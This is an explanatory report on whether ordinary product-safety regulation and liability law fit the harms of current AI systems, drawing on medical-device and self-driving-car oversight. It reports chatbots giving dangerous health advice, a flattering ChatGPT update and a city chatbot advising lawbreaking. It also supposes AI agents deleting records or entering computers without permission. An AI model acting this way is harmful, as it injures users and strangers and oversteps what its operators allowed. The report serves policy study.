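# Whether the Risks of Current AI Systems Fit Within Ordinary Product-Safety Regulation

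## How product-safety law works and which AI risks are in question

Product-safety regulation sets rules that a product must meet before and after sale, and a public authority enforces them and can demand fixes or withdrawal. Product liability is the law under which people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from those who made or sold it. Legislatures and courts built both around physical goods such as cars, drugs and household appliances. Lawyers, regulators and computer scientists now disagree over whether the same rules can deal with the harm AI systems cause. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the normal-technology view, that AI is a transformative but controllable tool whose effects and risks follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. Their critics think AI differs from those technologies in ways that rules written for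 cars and drugs cannot handle.

### A dangerous answer

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in a medical journal, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, after reading on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that bromide can take the place of chloride. Bromide builds up in the body and impairs the nervous system. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He hallucinated and tried to escape from the hospital, but recovered over a three-week stay.

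His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT wrote. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what can replace chloride, its reply also included bromide. The reply contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989, after which bromism became rare. But a man who had sought diet advice from ChatGPT was still able to order the chemical online, and he used it as salt. Asked about the case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous*, OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, under which ChatGPT is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Yet 40 million users ask ChatGPT health questions every day, according to an OpenAI figure repeated in Reuters' *ChatGPT's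 advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026). ChatGPT's stated use therefore differs from its actual use, and much of product law depends on which one counts.

### A product with a known use

Every product-safety scheme starts by classifying a product by its type and use. This is easy for cars because everyone agrees what a car is for, so it makes sense for the United States to have separate numbered safety standards for brake hoses, head restraints, windscreen defrosting and child seats. The use for which the maker supplies a product is called its intended purpose, and it often determines which authority is in charge. Under this arrangement, known as sectoral regulation, one body sets the rules for transport and another for medicine, whatever technology is inside the product.

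A general chatbot is harder to classify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the FDA describes products built on generative AI as ranging from those outside its authority to medical devices it oversees. The agency admits that this has confused people, particularly when nobody has promoted the product for medical use.

Many American courts have limited product liability to tangible goods and treated software as a service or a vehicle for ideas, although some recent rulings have treated chatbots as products. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. It excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, but does not expressly classify a chatbot's answer as either product or information.

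EU legislators were firmer about use, requiring courts that apply the directive to consider reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. So a maker could not escape liability just by saying its chatbot is not for health advice. The directive does not cover the bromide case because, according to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products placed on the market (first supplied for sale or use) after 9 December 2026.

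### Testing or approval before sale

Lawyers call rules that act before anyone is hurt *ex ante* and rules that act afterwards *ex post*. The strictest ex ante rules require approval before sale. A drug company, for example, must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The rules for American car makers are looser. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's 2013 account of its compliance office, states that the agency does not issue approvals. Instead, its staff select models each year, buy the cars from ordinary dealerships to get what a customer would get, and pay independent laboratories to test them.

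Tests on a few purchased cars can apply to the whole production run because every car of that model follows one fixed design. AI systems often have no fixed design. A developer (the company that builds an AI model or system) can change a chatbot after release, and the chatbot's replies depend on what the user typed earlier, so a test result holds only for the version and questions tested. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that keep learning while in use. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* reports that the agency's traditional approach would require a new submission for each change, and that the agency has been moving towards checks after release.

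### Compensation for defects

If a car injures someone despite the standards, the injured person can sue. Under negligence, they must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they need only prove that a defect caused the injury. The vast majority of American states have adopted some form of the strict liability rule since 1965. The rule, reprinted in CALI's law-school casebook *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". According to Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, courts adopted it because manufacturers are in the best position to test and can spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices, and because a victim can rarely find out what went wrong inside a factory.

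American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one car that leaves the plant with a substandard bolt.
- A design defect is a fault in the design, present in every copy. On one influential definition, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- A warning defect is the absence of instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

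Strict liability still applies in full mainly to manufacturing defects. For design, as Sharkey explains, most courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, and for warnings they ask what was reasonable, so both tests are close to negligence. These tests matter for AI because claims about chatbots are mostly about design and warnings. In the bromide case, the obvious alternative design is a chatbot that asks why someone wants to replace chloride.

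A claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury, since a car with no defect can still run someone over. *Ford v. Ledesma*, a Texas case in CALI's casebook, shows how hard this can be even when there is a physical wreck to examine. Tiburicio Ledesma's new pickup had covered about 4,100 miles when he hit two parked cars. He said the rear axle assembly had come apart and caused the crash, while Ford said the crash had broken the axle assembly. A jury awarded him $215,380, but in 2007 the state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the jurors had not had to decide whether any part deviated from Ford's specifications. In Texas, a malfunction alone is generally not enough, and the claimant must identify a specific defect and rule out other causes.

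The man with bromism would have a harder time proving his case. The conversation, which is the key evidence, is missing, and his own decision and an online purchase came between the answer and the illness. The EU directive eases the burden of proof. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court should presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to qualify, and the defendant may contest the presumption.

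Compensation also depends on identifying a maker to pay it. A car carries its manufacturer's name, but an AI product may combine one company's model with another company's application and be used by a third party, the deployer. EU law lets the injured person claim from both the maker of the whole product and the maker of a defective component, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

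### Monitoring and withdrawal after sale

Some faults appear only once a product is in general use, so the last part of the system is post-market monitoring, which collects evidence of faults after release. US car makers must by law report safety problems in vehicles already on the road, according to the American Automotive Policy Council, an industry body. If a car fails one of NHTSA's tests, the agency investigates and may press the maker to recall the model. If the maker refuses, the agency can hold a public hearing and make a formal finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* attributes an 80% fall in the fatality rate over six decades partly to federal standards, better vehicle designs and more automation, but does not separate their effects.

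Lawsuits contribute to this process. Sharkey calls their effect "information-forcing". The prospect of being sued gives a manufacturer reason to keep testing, and information disclosed in court can reach the regulator. She is thinking mainly of drugs, because trials before approval cannot show how a medicine will act in a much larger and more varied population. The argument applies fairly well to chatbots, provided that injuries come to light and someone can trace them to the product.

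An AI model can be easier to withdraw than a car, because a developer that runs it on its own computers can remove it for everyone without waiting for owners to visit a garage. Reuters reports that in 2025 OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that it retired the model in February 2026. Injuries from AI are harder to learn about. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes work by Binghamton University researchers, who say that when a chatbot's health guidance does harm, "no record exists outside the platform" and users have no channel for reporting it. The bromide case became public because the patient eventually told his doctors about ChatGPT and they wrote it up.

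### The harms in question

Current AI systems do harm in several ways, and the working parts of product-safety law do not fit them all equally well.

Accidents are the most familiar AI risk. In an accident, a system performs badly at a known, intended use and causes physical injury, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Sharkey notes that someone has already been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom.

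Harm to the user through conversation includes the bromide case and the harms alleged in several pending lawsuits. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT told a Florida man with dizzy spells to stay at home in the weeks before a near-fatal embolism. Another alleges that it gave a 19-year-old advice on combining drugs before his fatal overdose. Scripps News' *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice* reports that the family in the overdose case is suing under both product liability and negligence. OpenAI has responded in both cases that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The cause of such harm is hard to trace because the product acts through what a person comes to believe.

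Misuse by others occurs when someone uses a system to injure a third party. Sharkey's example is an image generator that users retrain on sexual abuse material to make fake images of minors. She thinks the developer may have a duty to build safeguards once it learns of the practice, whereas a car maker is not normally liable when someone uses its car as a getaway vehicle.

AI agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps, can take unauthorised actions when companies use them without a person approving each step. An agent told to repair a program might delete records or enter a computer it has no permission to use. The victim may be a stranger to both the developer and the user. Most EU product duties begin when a product goes on the market, so they may not yet apply if this happens during the developer's own tests.

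Other harms are spread across society, in losses too small, numerous or indirect for an ordinary injury claim. Patients have sued an American health insurer over an algorithm that allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches without meaningful review, but their lawsuit relies on consumer-protection and other laws. Product liability would not help much in Europe either, because under the EU directive, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim on their own.

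Critics of the normal-technology view also argue that AI differs from earlier products in its generality, autonomy and speed of adoption. A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks and go into many products, so there is no single use to test it for. An AI agent may take a harmful step that neither its developer nor its user chose. And millions of people may depend on a system before a regulator has gathered evidence about it.

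### Three separate claims

People who say that ordinary product law is enough for AI may mean that its harms resemble old harms, that existing law already covers them, or that existing kinds of law could cover them if adapted. The early history of the car shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Cars hurt people in largely familiar ways, though on a new scale, but American law at first let only the dealer sue the manufacturer, because only the dealer had a contract with it. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from the age of the stagecoach "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day", and his New York court made a modest change to the law that opened negligence claims to drivers and even pedestrians.

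An AI risk's similarity to an older risk can even weaken the case that product law covers it. A chatbot's bad advice about what is safe to eat closely resembles the advice in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, whose readers fell severely ill after relying on it. They sued the publisher in product liability and lost because the court regarded the book's contents as thought and expression rather than a product.

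It is still unclear whether American law already covers the harms of AI. The Congressional Research Service found in August 2026 that most of the health-related suits it surveyed were at an early stage and that none had produced a finding on the merits. US Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed a bill to settle part of the question. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*.

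Sharkey defends adapting product law to AI and expects it to stretch as it did for cars and mass production. She wants FDA-style review before sale, combined with liability afterwards. Her opponents reply that no earlier technology has been as disruptive. Her historical cases are good evidence that courts can expand who may sue and what counts as a product, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because the products in those cases did not choose their own actions.

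## The case for treating current AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and that familiar kinds of policy can keep it under control. Like Sharkey, they reason from history, but they look at how past technologies spread and how governments dealt with dangerous industries. They present their view as a worldview rather than a proof, and their forecasts as the middle of a range of possible outcomes.

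### The argument in five premises

Much of the essay concerns work and economic growth. Its argument about accidents comes down to five premises:

1. AI does harm mainly when people put it to use, not when a developer builds a model.
2. People put it to use one sector at a time, at different speeds.
3. The sectors where mistakes cost most already have safety rules, which apply whether or not a product contains AI.
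4. Developers and deployers have their own reasons to prevent accidents.
5. Where those reasons are too weak, regulation can fill the gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments can deal with AI accidents without drastic measures such as requiring a licence to build a model. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to that subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

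The premise about use depends on separating a model from what people do with it. In a 2025 conversation for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan described four stages: invention, product development, diffusion, and adaptation, when industries and sometimes laws change. A new model belongs to the invention stage. It does not injure a patient until someone builds a product around it and a clinic or patient relies on that product.

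Narayanan and Kapoor cite existing rules such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. They think governments can and must regulate AI when it enters a new area where mistakes are serious. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated high-speed trading may have contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

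Proponents of this view expect companies to keep AI under control for commercial reasons, because a product that makes costly mistakes is hard to sell. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as giving a system access only to the data and tools it needs, making its actions reversible, or having it stop automatically when it crosses a set limit.

These premises make it plausible that existing kinds of law could handle AI accidents if governments adapted them, but not that current law already does. Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety regulation *should* fill the gaps, and whether it does depends on legislators and regulators. Regulation did fill the gaps after the Flash Crash, but only once the damage had been done.

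The inference from one sector's rules to a general chatbot is also weak. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, medical regulators have an obvious product to examine and a buyer to question. But the man who replaced his salt with bromide used ChatGPT, a general product, for a medical decision on his own. The premises also don't cover accidents during a developer's own tests, before anyone has put the system to use in any sector.

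Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that commercial incentives may not always make companies careful. A company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, for example if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. Competition might also reward carelessness, and fear of embarrassment does not always prevent it, even in government. They cite a New York City chatbot, evidently released without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law.

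### Evidence from earlier safety races

A firm that saves money on safety can undercut a careful rival, which then has a reason to cut corners too. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such races as common and solvable. Their American examples are steamboats in the 19th century, mining in the 19th and 20th, food and worker safety in meatpacking in the late 19th and early 20th, fire safety in garment factories in the early 20th, and early aviation. In their account, firms raced because other people bore the cost of accidents, and because customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. The races ended once regulation made firms bear that cost. Governments can do this through standards and inspections, liability, or labels and certificates that show buyers what they are getting.

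The list is better evidence that races happen than that regulation ends them. It covers all five industries in one sentence, without naming any laws or giving accident figures from before and after regulation. The dates also span long periods, so the examples do not show that governments acted quickly. Most of the victims were hurt in a particular factory, mine, boat or aircraft, which made it fairly easy to tell who was responsible.

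The rule in *MacPherson v. Buick*, which let injured drivers sue the manufacturer, made it more expensive for carmakers to skip safety checks. Suppose one car in 10,000 has a faulty part that causes a $50,000 injury, and a $1 check on each car would catch it. The average harm is $5 per car, so the check is worth making. If the driver cannot sue, a manufacturer that skips the check saves $1 per car and can charge less than a rival that makes it. After *MacPherson*, skipping the check saves $1 but costs $5 per car in compensation on average, which puts the careless firm at a disadvantage.

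But if only one injured driver in ten can prove what went wrong, the expected compensation falls to 50 cents per car, and skipping the check is again cheaper than doing it.

Even for cars, the right to sue after *MacPherson* at first did more to address defective parts than bad designs, which matter more for chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the automobile, people did not think of safety as the manufacturer's responsibility, and they cite *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous car design. According to Sharkey, most product cases at that time still concerned manufacturing defects, and claims about design became common only later.

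### Limits the authors state

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. Critics have blamed its feed algorithms, which are a kind of AI, for many social ills. TikTok's success pressured competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations. Market forces did not correct the problem, and regulators were slow to act.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives two reasons why safety has gone better in transport than in social media. First, when a vehicle crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product failure, and the company's reputation suffers at once. The harm done by a social media feed is extremely hard to attribute, and researchers still disagree about it. Second, transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. The paper cites aviation, where regulators held AI to the existing standards instead of lowering them, and self-driving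 cars, where it credits Waymo's caution with helping the company overtake Cruise.

In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan said that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media, and that governments will have to respond faster to AI, though with their normal tools. Lawsuits were slow to arrive too. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) cites a Bloomberg Law count, published in March 2023, of 186 federal complaints involving major social media platforms since 2016. Of these, 179 were filed in the 12 months before publication.

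Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Chatbots have features of both. As with a transport accident, a poisoning or an overdose has a date and a victim, and a saved conversation can show what the chatbot told that person. But as with a social media feed, the harm depends on what the user believes and chooses to do.

"AI as Normal Technology" claims that countries will not race each other to lower AI safety standards. It compares AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power stations, which mostly harm the country that allowed them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe power stations, and in many places a public backlash held nuclear power back. The paper acknowledges that this comparison works only for civilian uses. It excludes military AI, which involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need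 separate study.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. In April 2025 they had seen no example of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Whether that is still true depends partly on whether asking a chatbot about one's health counts as consequential.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

For policy, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a scheme from the American legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. *Resilience* (Marchant and Stevens, 2017) sorts the tools for governing new technologies into four approaches and gives an example of where each might be the main one.

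| Approach | When it acts | Effect on the technology | Leading example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | After harm | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger from the available science and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits chemicals because laboratories can test them before sale, but where data are missing, the answer depends on assumptions. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates for dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic chemicals, that differed 1,600-fold even though they came from the same experiments.

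Precaution means holding a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Marchant and Stevens favour it for work on more contagious flu viruses, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. Elsewhere they object that supporters of precaution rarely define how much evidence is enough to block or approve a product, and tend to overlook the benefits people lose while waiting.

Liability gives manufacturers a strong reason to be careful, but victims can find it impossible to prove their case. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone with lung damage from carbon nanotubes, tiny fibres that many companies use. The victim would struggle to identify the right company or find studies that a court would accept, and the company might have closed by the time the illness appeared. Even a successful claim may come too late. Asbestos gave hundreds of thousands of workers a cancer called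 mesothelioma, and preventing those illnesses would have been far better than compensating the workers afterwards.

Resilience is the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. It requires preparation, such as backup systems, shutdown switches and monitoring for early signs of trouble.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that the two advance approaches suit AI poorly, because its risks are hard to identify before release. For example, the developers of an early Bing chatbot apparently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and it behaved erratically in long ones. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Narayanan and Kapoor rate liability higher, but they worry that causation is uncertain and that liability could discourage useful products. They prefer resilience, which includes mandatory reporting of harmful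 incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They also favour open release of models, though they accept that this could backfire if their view of AI is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that product law alone is enough, but their preference for resilience overlaps with it, because Marchant and Stevens count post-market monitoring and recall as forms of resilience. Approval before sale is harder to reconcile with that preference. Narayanan and Kapoor cite medical and aviation rules as a reason for confidence, and those rules include checks before use. The two positions are compatible if advance checks work for a product with one defined purpose but fail for a general model. General chatbots would then have less protection than the argument about existing sectors suggests.

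Marchant and Stevens also give limited support for choosing resilience for today's chatbots. Their short 2017 passage on AI is about a hypothetical superintelligence, which they considered too distant to justify giving up AI's benefits. For self-driving cars, an existing AI product, they chose liability. They advise governments to mix all four approaches, and according to a summary from ASU College of Law, where both teach, resilience "cannot and should not replace" the advance approaches entirely.

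Resilience depends on regulators being able to change course, which American rulemaking procedure makes difficult. Marchant and Stevens report that many major federal rules take six to eight years to write. One alternative is to approve a product in stages, starting with a small group of users. The European Medicines Agency tried this for drugs between 2014 and 2016 and judged the pilot a success, although it rejected most of companies' proposals. A German health institute objected that neither the agency nor the industry had worked out how to draw reliable conclusions from data gathered after approval. A regulator that approved AI products in stages would need to answer the same objection.

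### Sharkey's case for lawsuits

Sharkey gives lawsuits a larger role because she thinks they can produce the information that regulators lack. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough to write good rules. She quotes Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, who said that the leading makers of language models wanted regulation but had no good suggestions for how to do it. Meanwhile, some of the people who get hurt sue. Their cases reveal failures that no regulator predicted, and regulators can then use what was learned to write general rules. Sharkey therefore calls tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, a "transitional" form of regulation.

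One of Sharkey's examples is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. When it was new, nobody knew how much it threatened groundwater or health, and hasty rules might have blocked useful methods or locked in bad ones. The example shows why it is hard to regulate a technology in advance, but she does not describe a fracking lawsuit that led to a better rule.

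Drugs are a stronger example, since some of their effects appear only after approval. In a passage that Sharkey quotes, the US Supreme Court observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards. Federal law also requires drug makers to add a warning once there is reasonable evidence of a serious hazard, so there is an established process for using new evidence to make drugs safer. Most chatbots have no comparable process, though lawsuits may still influence their developers. At a Supreme Court hearing on YouTube's recommendations, Google's lawyer Lisa Blatt said she was worried about product liability claims but not defamation claims.

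Sharkey does not want regulators to wait for the courts to finish. She cites the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which says it began talking to the FDA in 2008. In 2010 the agency told the company that its tests needed approval, and in 2013 it ordered the company to stop marketing them. By then 23andMe had built a large private database of genetic information, which gave it an advantage over later competitors. A regulator that acts late may be able to stop a product but not undo its effects on the market.

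Other scholars doubt that product liability is the right branch of law. Ryan Abbott would judge a computer that replaces a person by the standard of a reasonable person, because he fears that strict liability would slow the adoption of safer machines. Bryan Choi would treat AI developers like professionals and apply malpractice law, because he thinks product law pays too little attention to the people who build a system. Sharkey replies that the usual test for design defects is already close to negligence, which largely answers Abbott's concern about strict liability in design claims. She adds that courts can examine developers' choices about training data and testing. In *Untangling AI Liability* (abstract on LexBlog), she and Kenneth Abraham argue that conventional tort principles, or slightly modified ones, can resolve many of the problems AI raises.

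Chatbots also raise the problem of shared responsibility, because the user's prompts help shape the answer. Sharkey would ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, a test that lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider". In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court considered equipment that became dangerous when asbestos parts were added later. The majority held that the equipment maker had a duty to warn, because it was often better placed to do so than the parts maker. The three dissenting judges also asked who could avoid the harm most cheaply, but chose the parts maker. The test is sensible, but judges who apply it can disagree. It also helps courts choose between defendants only after the claimant has linked the product to the injury, which Marchant and Stevens's nanotube victim cannot do.

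Sharkey would combine lawsuits with close review before sale, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can assess AI's risks well in advance. But in her law-journal article Sharkey also wants the FDA to shift its effort from approval towards monitoring after release, which narrows the disagreement. Stronger review could, however, block the lawsuits that Sharkey relies on for information. As The Regulatory Review explains, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks most product liability claims about it. Sharkey proposes that courts let a claim proceed if it raises a risk that the FDA did not weigh when it approved the device.

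The two sides also expect information about harms to come from different sources. Sharkey relies on injured people who can find a lawyer and prove a case. Narayanan and Kapoor would require companies to report incidents, which could reveal harms too small or too uncertain to support a lawsuit. Reports could also reach regulators sooner than a court's findings.

Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from Sharkey over the developers of general-purpose models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making these developers responsible for risks in particular settings, because they cannot know all the ways in which others will use a model. Sharkey would treat the model as a component and let courts hold its developer liable if it is defective. She would extend that liability to dangers that other people add later, provided the developer had reason to expect them. This condition narrows the disagreement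 to what a developer could have foreseen. OpenAI, for example, would struggle to argue that it could not foresee health questions, because its own figures show that they are common.

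## Approval and oversight by sector: medical devices and self-driving cars

Sharkey, Narayanan and Kapoor all draw on medicine and transport to support their confidence in ordinary regulation. American regulators have more experience with AI in these two fields than in any other. The FDA has authorised AI medical devices for about thirty years, and Alphabet's Waymo has run driverless taxis for the public since 2020. Some products in both fields have failed, so we can check how regulators responded.

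### How an AI medical device reaches the market

Take a program that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. To sell it in the United States, its maker goes through these steps:

1. The maker states the intended purpose, including which patients the program is for and who will act on its results. The FDA sets the level of scrutiny from this purpose and from the harm a wrong result could do.
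2. The maker looks for a similar device already legally on sale. If there is one, it can use pre-market notification, usually called 510(k), and argue that its program is "substantially equivalent" to the older device. If there is none and the risk is low or moderate, it can ask the FDA to recognise a new type of device, a route called De Novo. The riskiest devices need pre-market approval, a full review of safety and effectiveness.
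3. The maker submits its evidence. For imaging software this often means running the program on stored scans that specialists have already read.
4. The FDA authorises the device, asks for more evidence or refuses.
5. Once the device is on sale, the maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that it learns about.

Most AI medical devices go through 510(k) review, which is much less demanding than the review of a new drug. The maker has to show that its program is about as safe and effective as an older product, but not that patients do better when their doctors use it. The older product may itself have reached the market through comparison with an even older one.

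Makers who use the lighter 510(k) route get less protection from lawsuits. The Regulatory Review explains that the immunity *Riegel v. Medtronic* gave to fully approved devices does not cover devices cleared through 510(k). So for most AI devices, patients can still sue over risks that the FDA did not examine closely. But they first have to find out that software contributed to a wrong diagnosis, and a hospital may never tell them which program analyzed their scan.

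### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI software usually want to keep improving it, and a new submission for every significant change would be slow. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and how the changes would affect the device's benefits and risks. It can then release any change that stays within the plan without a new submission.

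Suppose the maker of the brain-scan program expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program on images from that scanner and release the new version, but only if that version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If the maker wants the program to detect tumours too, it needs a new submission, because that is a different purpose.

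This solves much of the problem of products that change after approval, but it depends on the maker knowing what sort of change is coming and on everyone agreeing what a correct answer looks like. Both are realistic for a program that detects bleeding, but much less so for a general chatbot that people happen to use for health advice.

### The evidence behind 1,614 devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page lists AI devices that the agency has authorised for sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a software company, reports that the page had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026 and that 76% of them were in radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and says that none of the devices uses generative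 AI or a large language model.

The FDA's experience is mostly with programs that look for particular things in medical images. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that a July 2026 study of the FDA's full list of AI devices found few in many specialties that account for much of American medical care. Radiology is probably the easiest place to start because hospitals already store scans digitally and a maker can compare a program's reading with a specialist's.

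Authorisation does not guarantee that anyone tested a device on patients. A 2025 analysis in *JAMA Network Open* reviewed the public summaries of 903 listed devices and found a clinical performance study for only a little over half. Many of those studies used old records, and very few were randomised trials. Some devices may have been studied without the summaries mentioning it, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot rely on studies it has no access to.

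The recall record suggests that checks before sale missed faults in AI medical devices that ordinary use exposed, often within months. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because a device with no recalls may work well, or it may have few users and nobody checking its results.

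### Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, built a tool that predicted sepsis from patients' records and alerted staff. Many American hospitals used it before independent researchers had published a thorough test.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of the sepsis tool in 2021. They compared the tool's scores with patients' outcomes, using records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in about 7% of the stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the tool missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

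The researchers also measured how well the tool ranked patients by risk, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the tool scored 0.63 at Michigan. The study covered one hospital system, so the tool may have done better elsewhere. Epic has since reworked it.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain one reason for the gap. The model's training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Doctors prescribe those antibiotics when they suspect the disease, so the model looked accurate in testing, but a warning that arrives after the prescription is of little use.

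The FDA does not appear to have reviewed the tool before hospitals adopted it. A 2016 law exempts some software that only advises doctors, as long as they can check the reasons for its advice themselves, and many suppliers treated their products as exempt. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that classed software that warns of sepsis as regulated. In 2024 it authorised a different company's AI sepsis test, which that company described as the first of its kind.

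Narayanan and Kapoor use the Epic case to show that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious, because complex models are hard to test. The case also counts against their premise that high-risk sectors already have safety rules that apply to AI. Medicine has more such rules than almost any other sector, but this tool fell under an exemption and spread widely. Academics with access to their own hospital's records found the fault, though they had no duty to look for it.

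### Permits and crash reports for self-driving cars

American law treats a car that drives itself differently from one that helps a driver. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 on SAE International's scale of driving automation, which means that under certain conditions they do all the driving without human supervision. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

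NHTSA does not approve self-driving software before use, just as it does not approve other cars. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars or use them to serve the public, and the DMV can restrict or suspend that permit without a trial.

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes, and NHTSA added a similar national rule, its Standing General Order, in 2021. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal rule was mainly meant to help NHTSA find defects and enforce recalls. It points out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes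 its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody outside those other companies can work out how often their cars crash per mile.

The reports are also hard to compare with data on human crashes. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, while until 2025 robotaxi companies had to report damage as minor as a scraped undercarriage. To make a fair comparison, IIHS researchers read the reports from 2021 to 2024 one at a time and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes: 89 involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise vehicles and 20 involving other companies' vehicles.

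### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes with no human driver, out of 89 crashes in total, over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to the figures in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on few miles.

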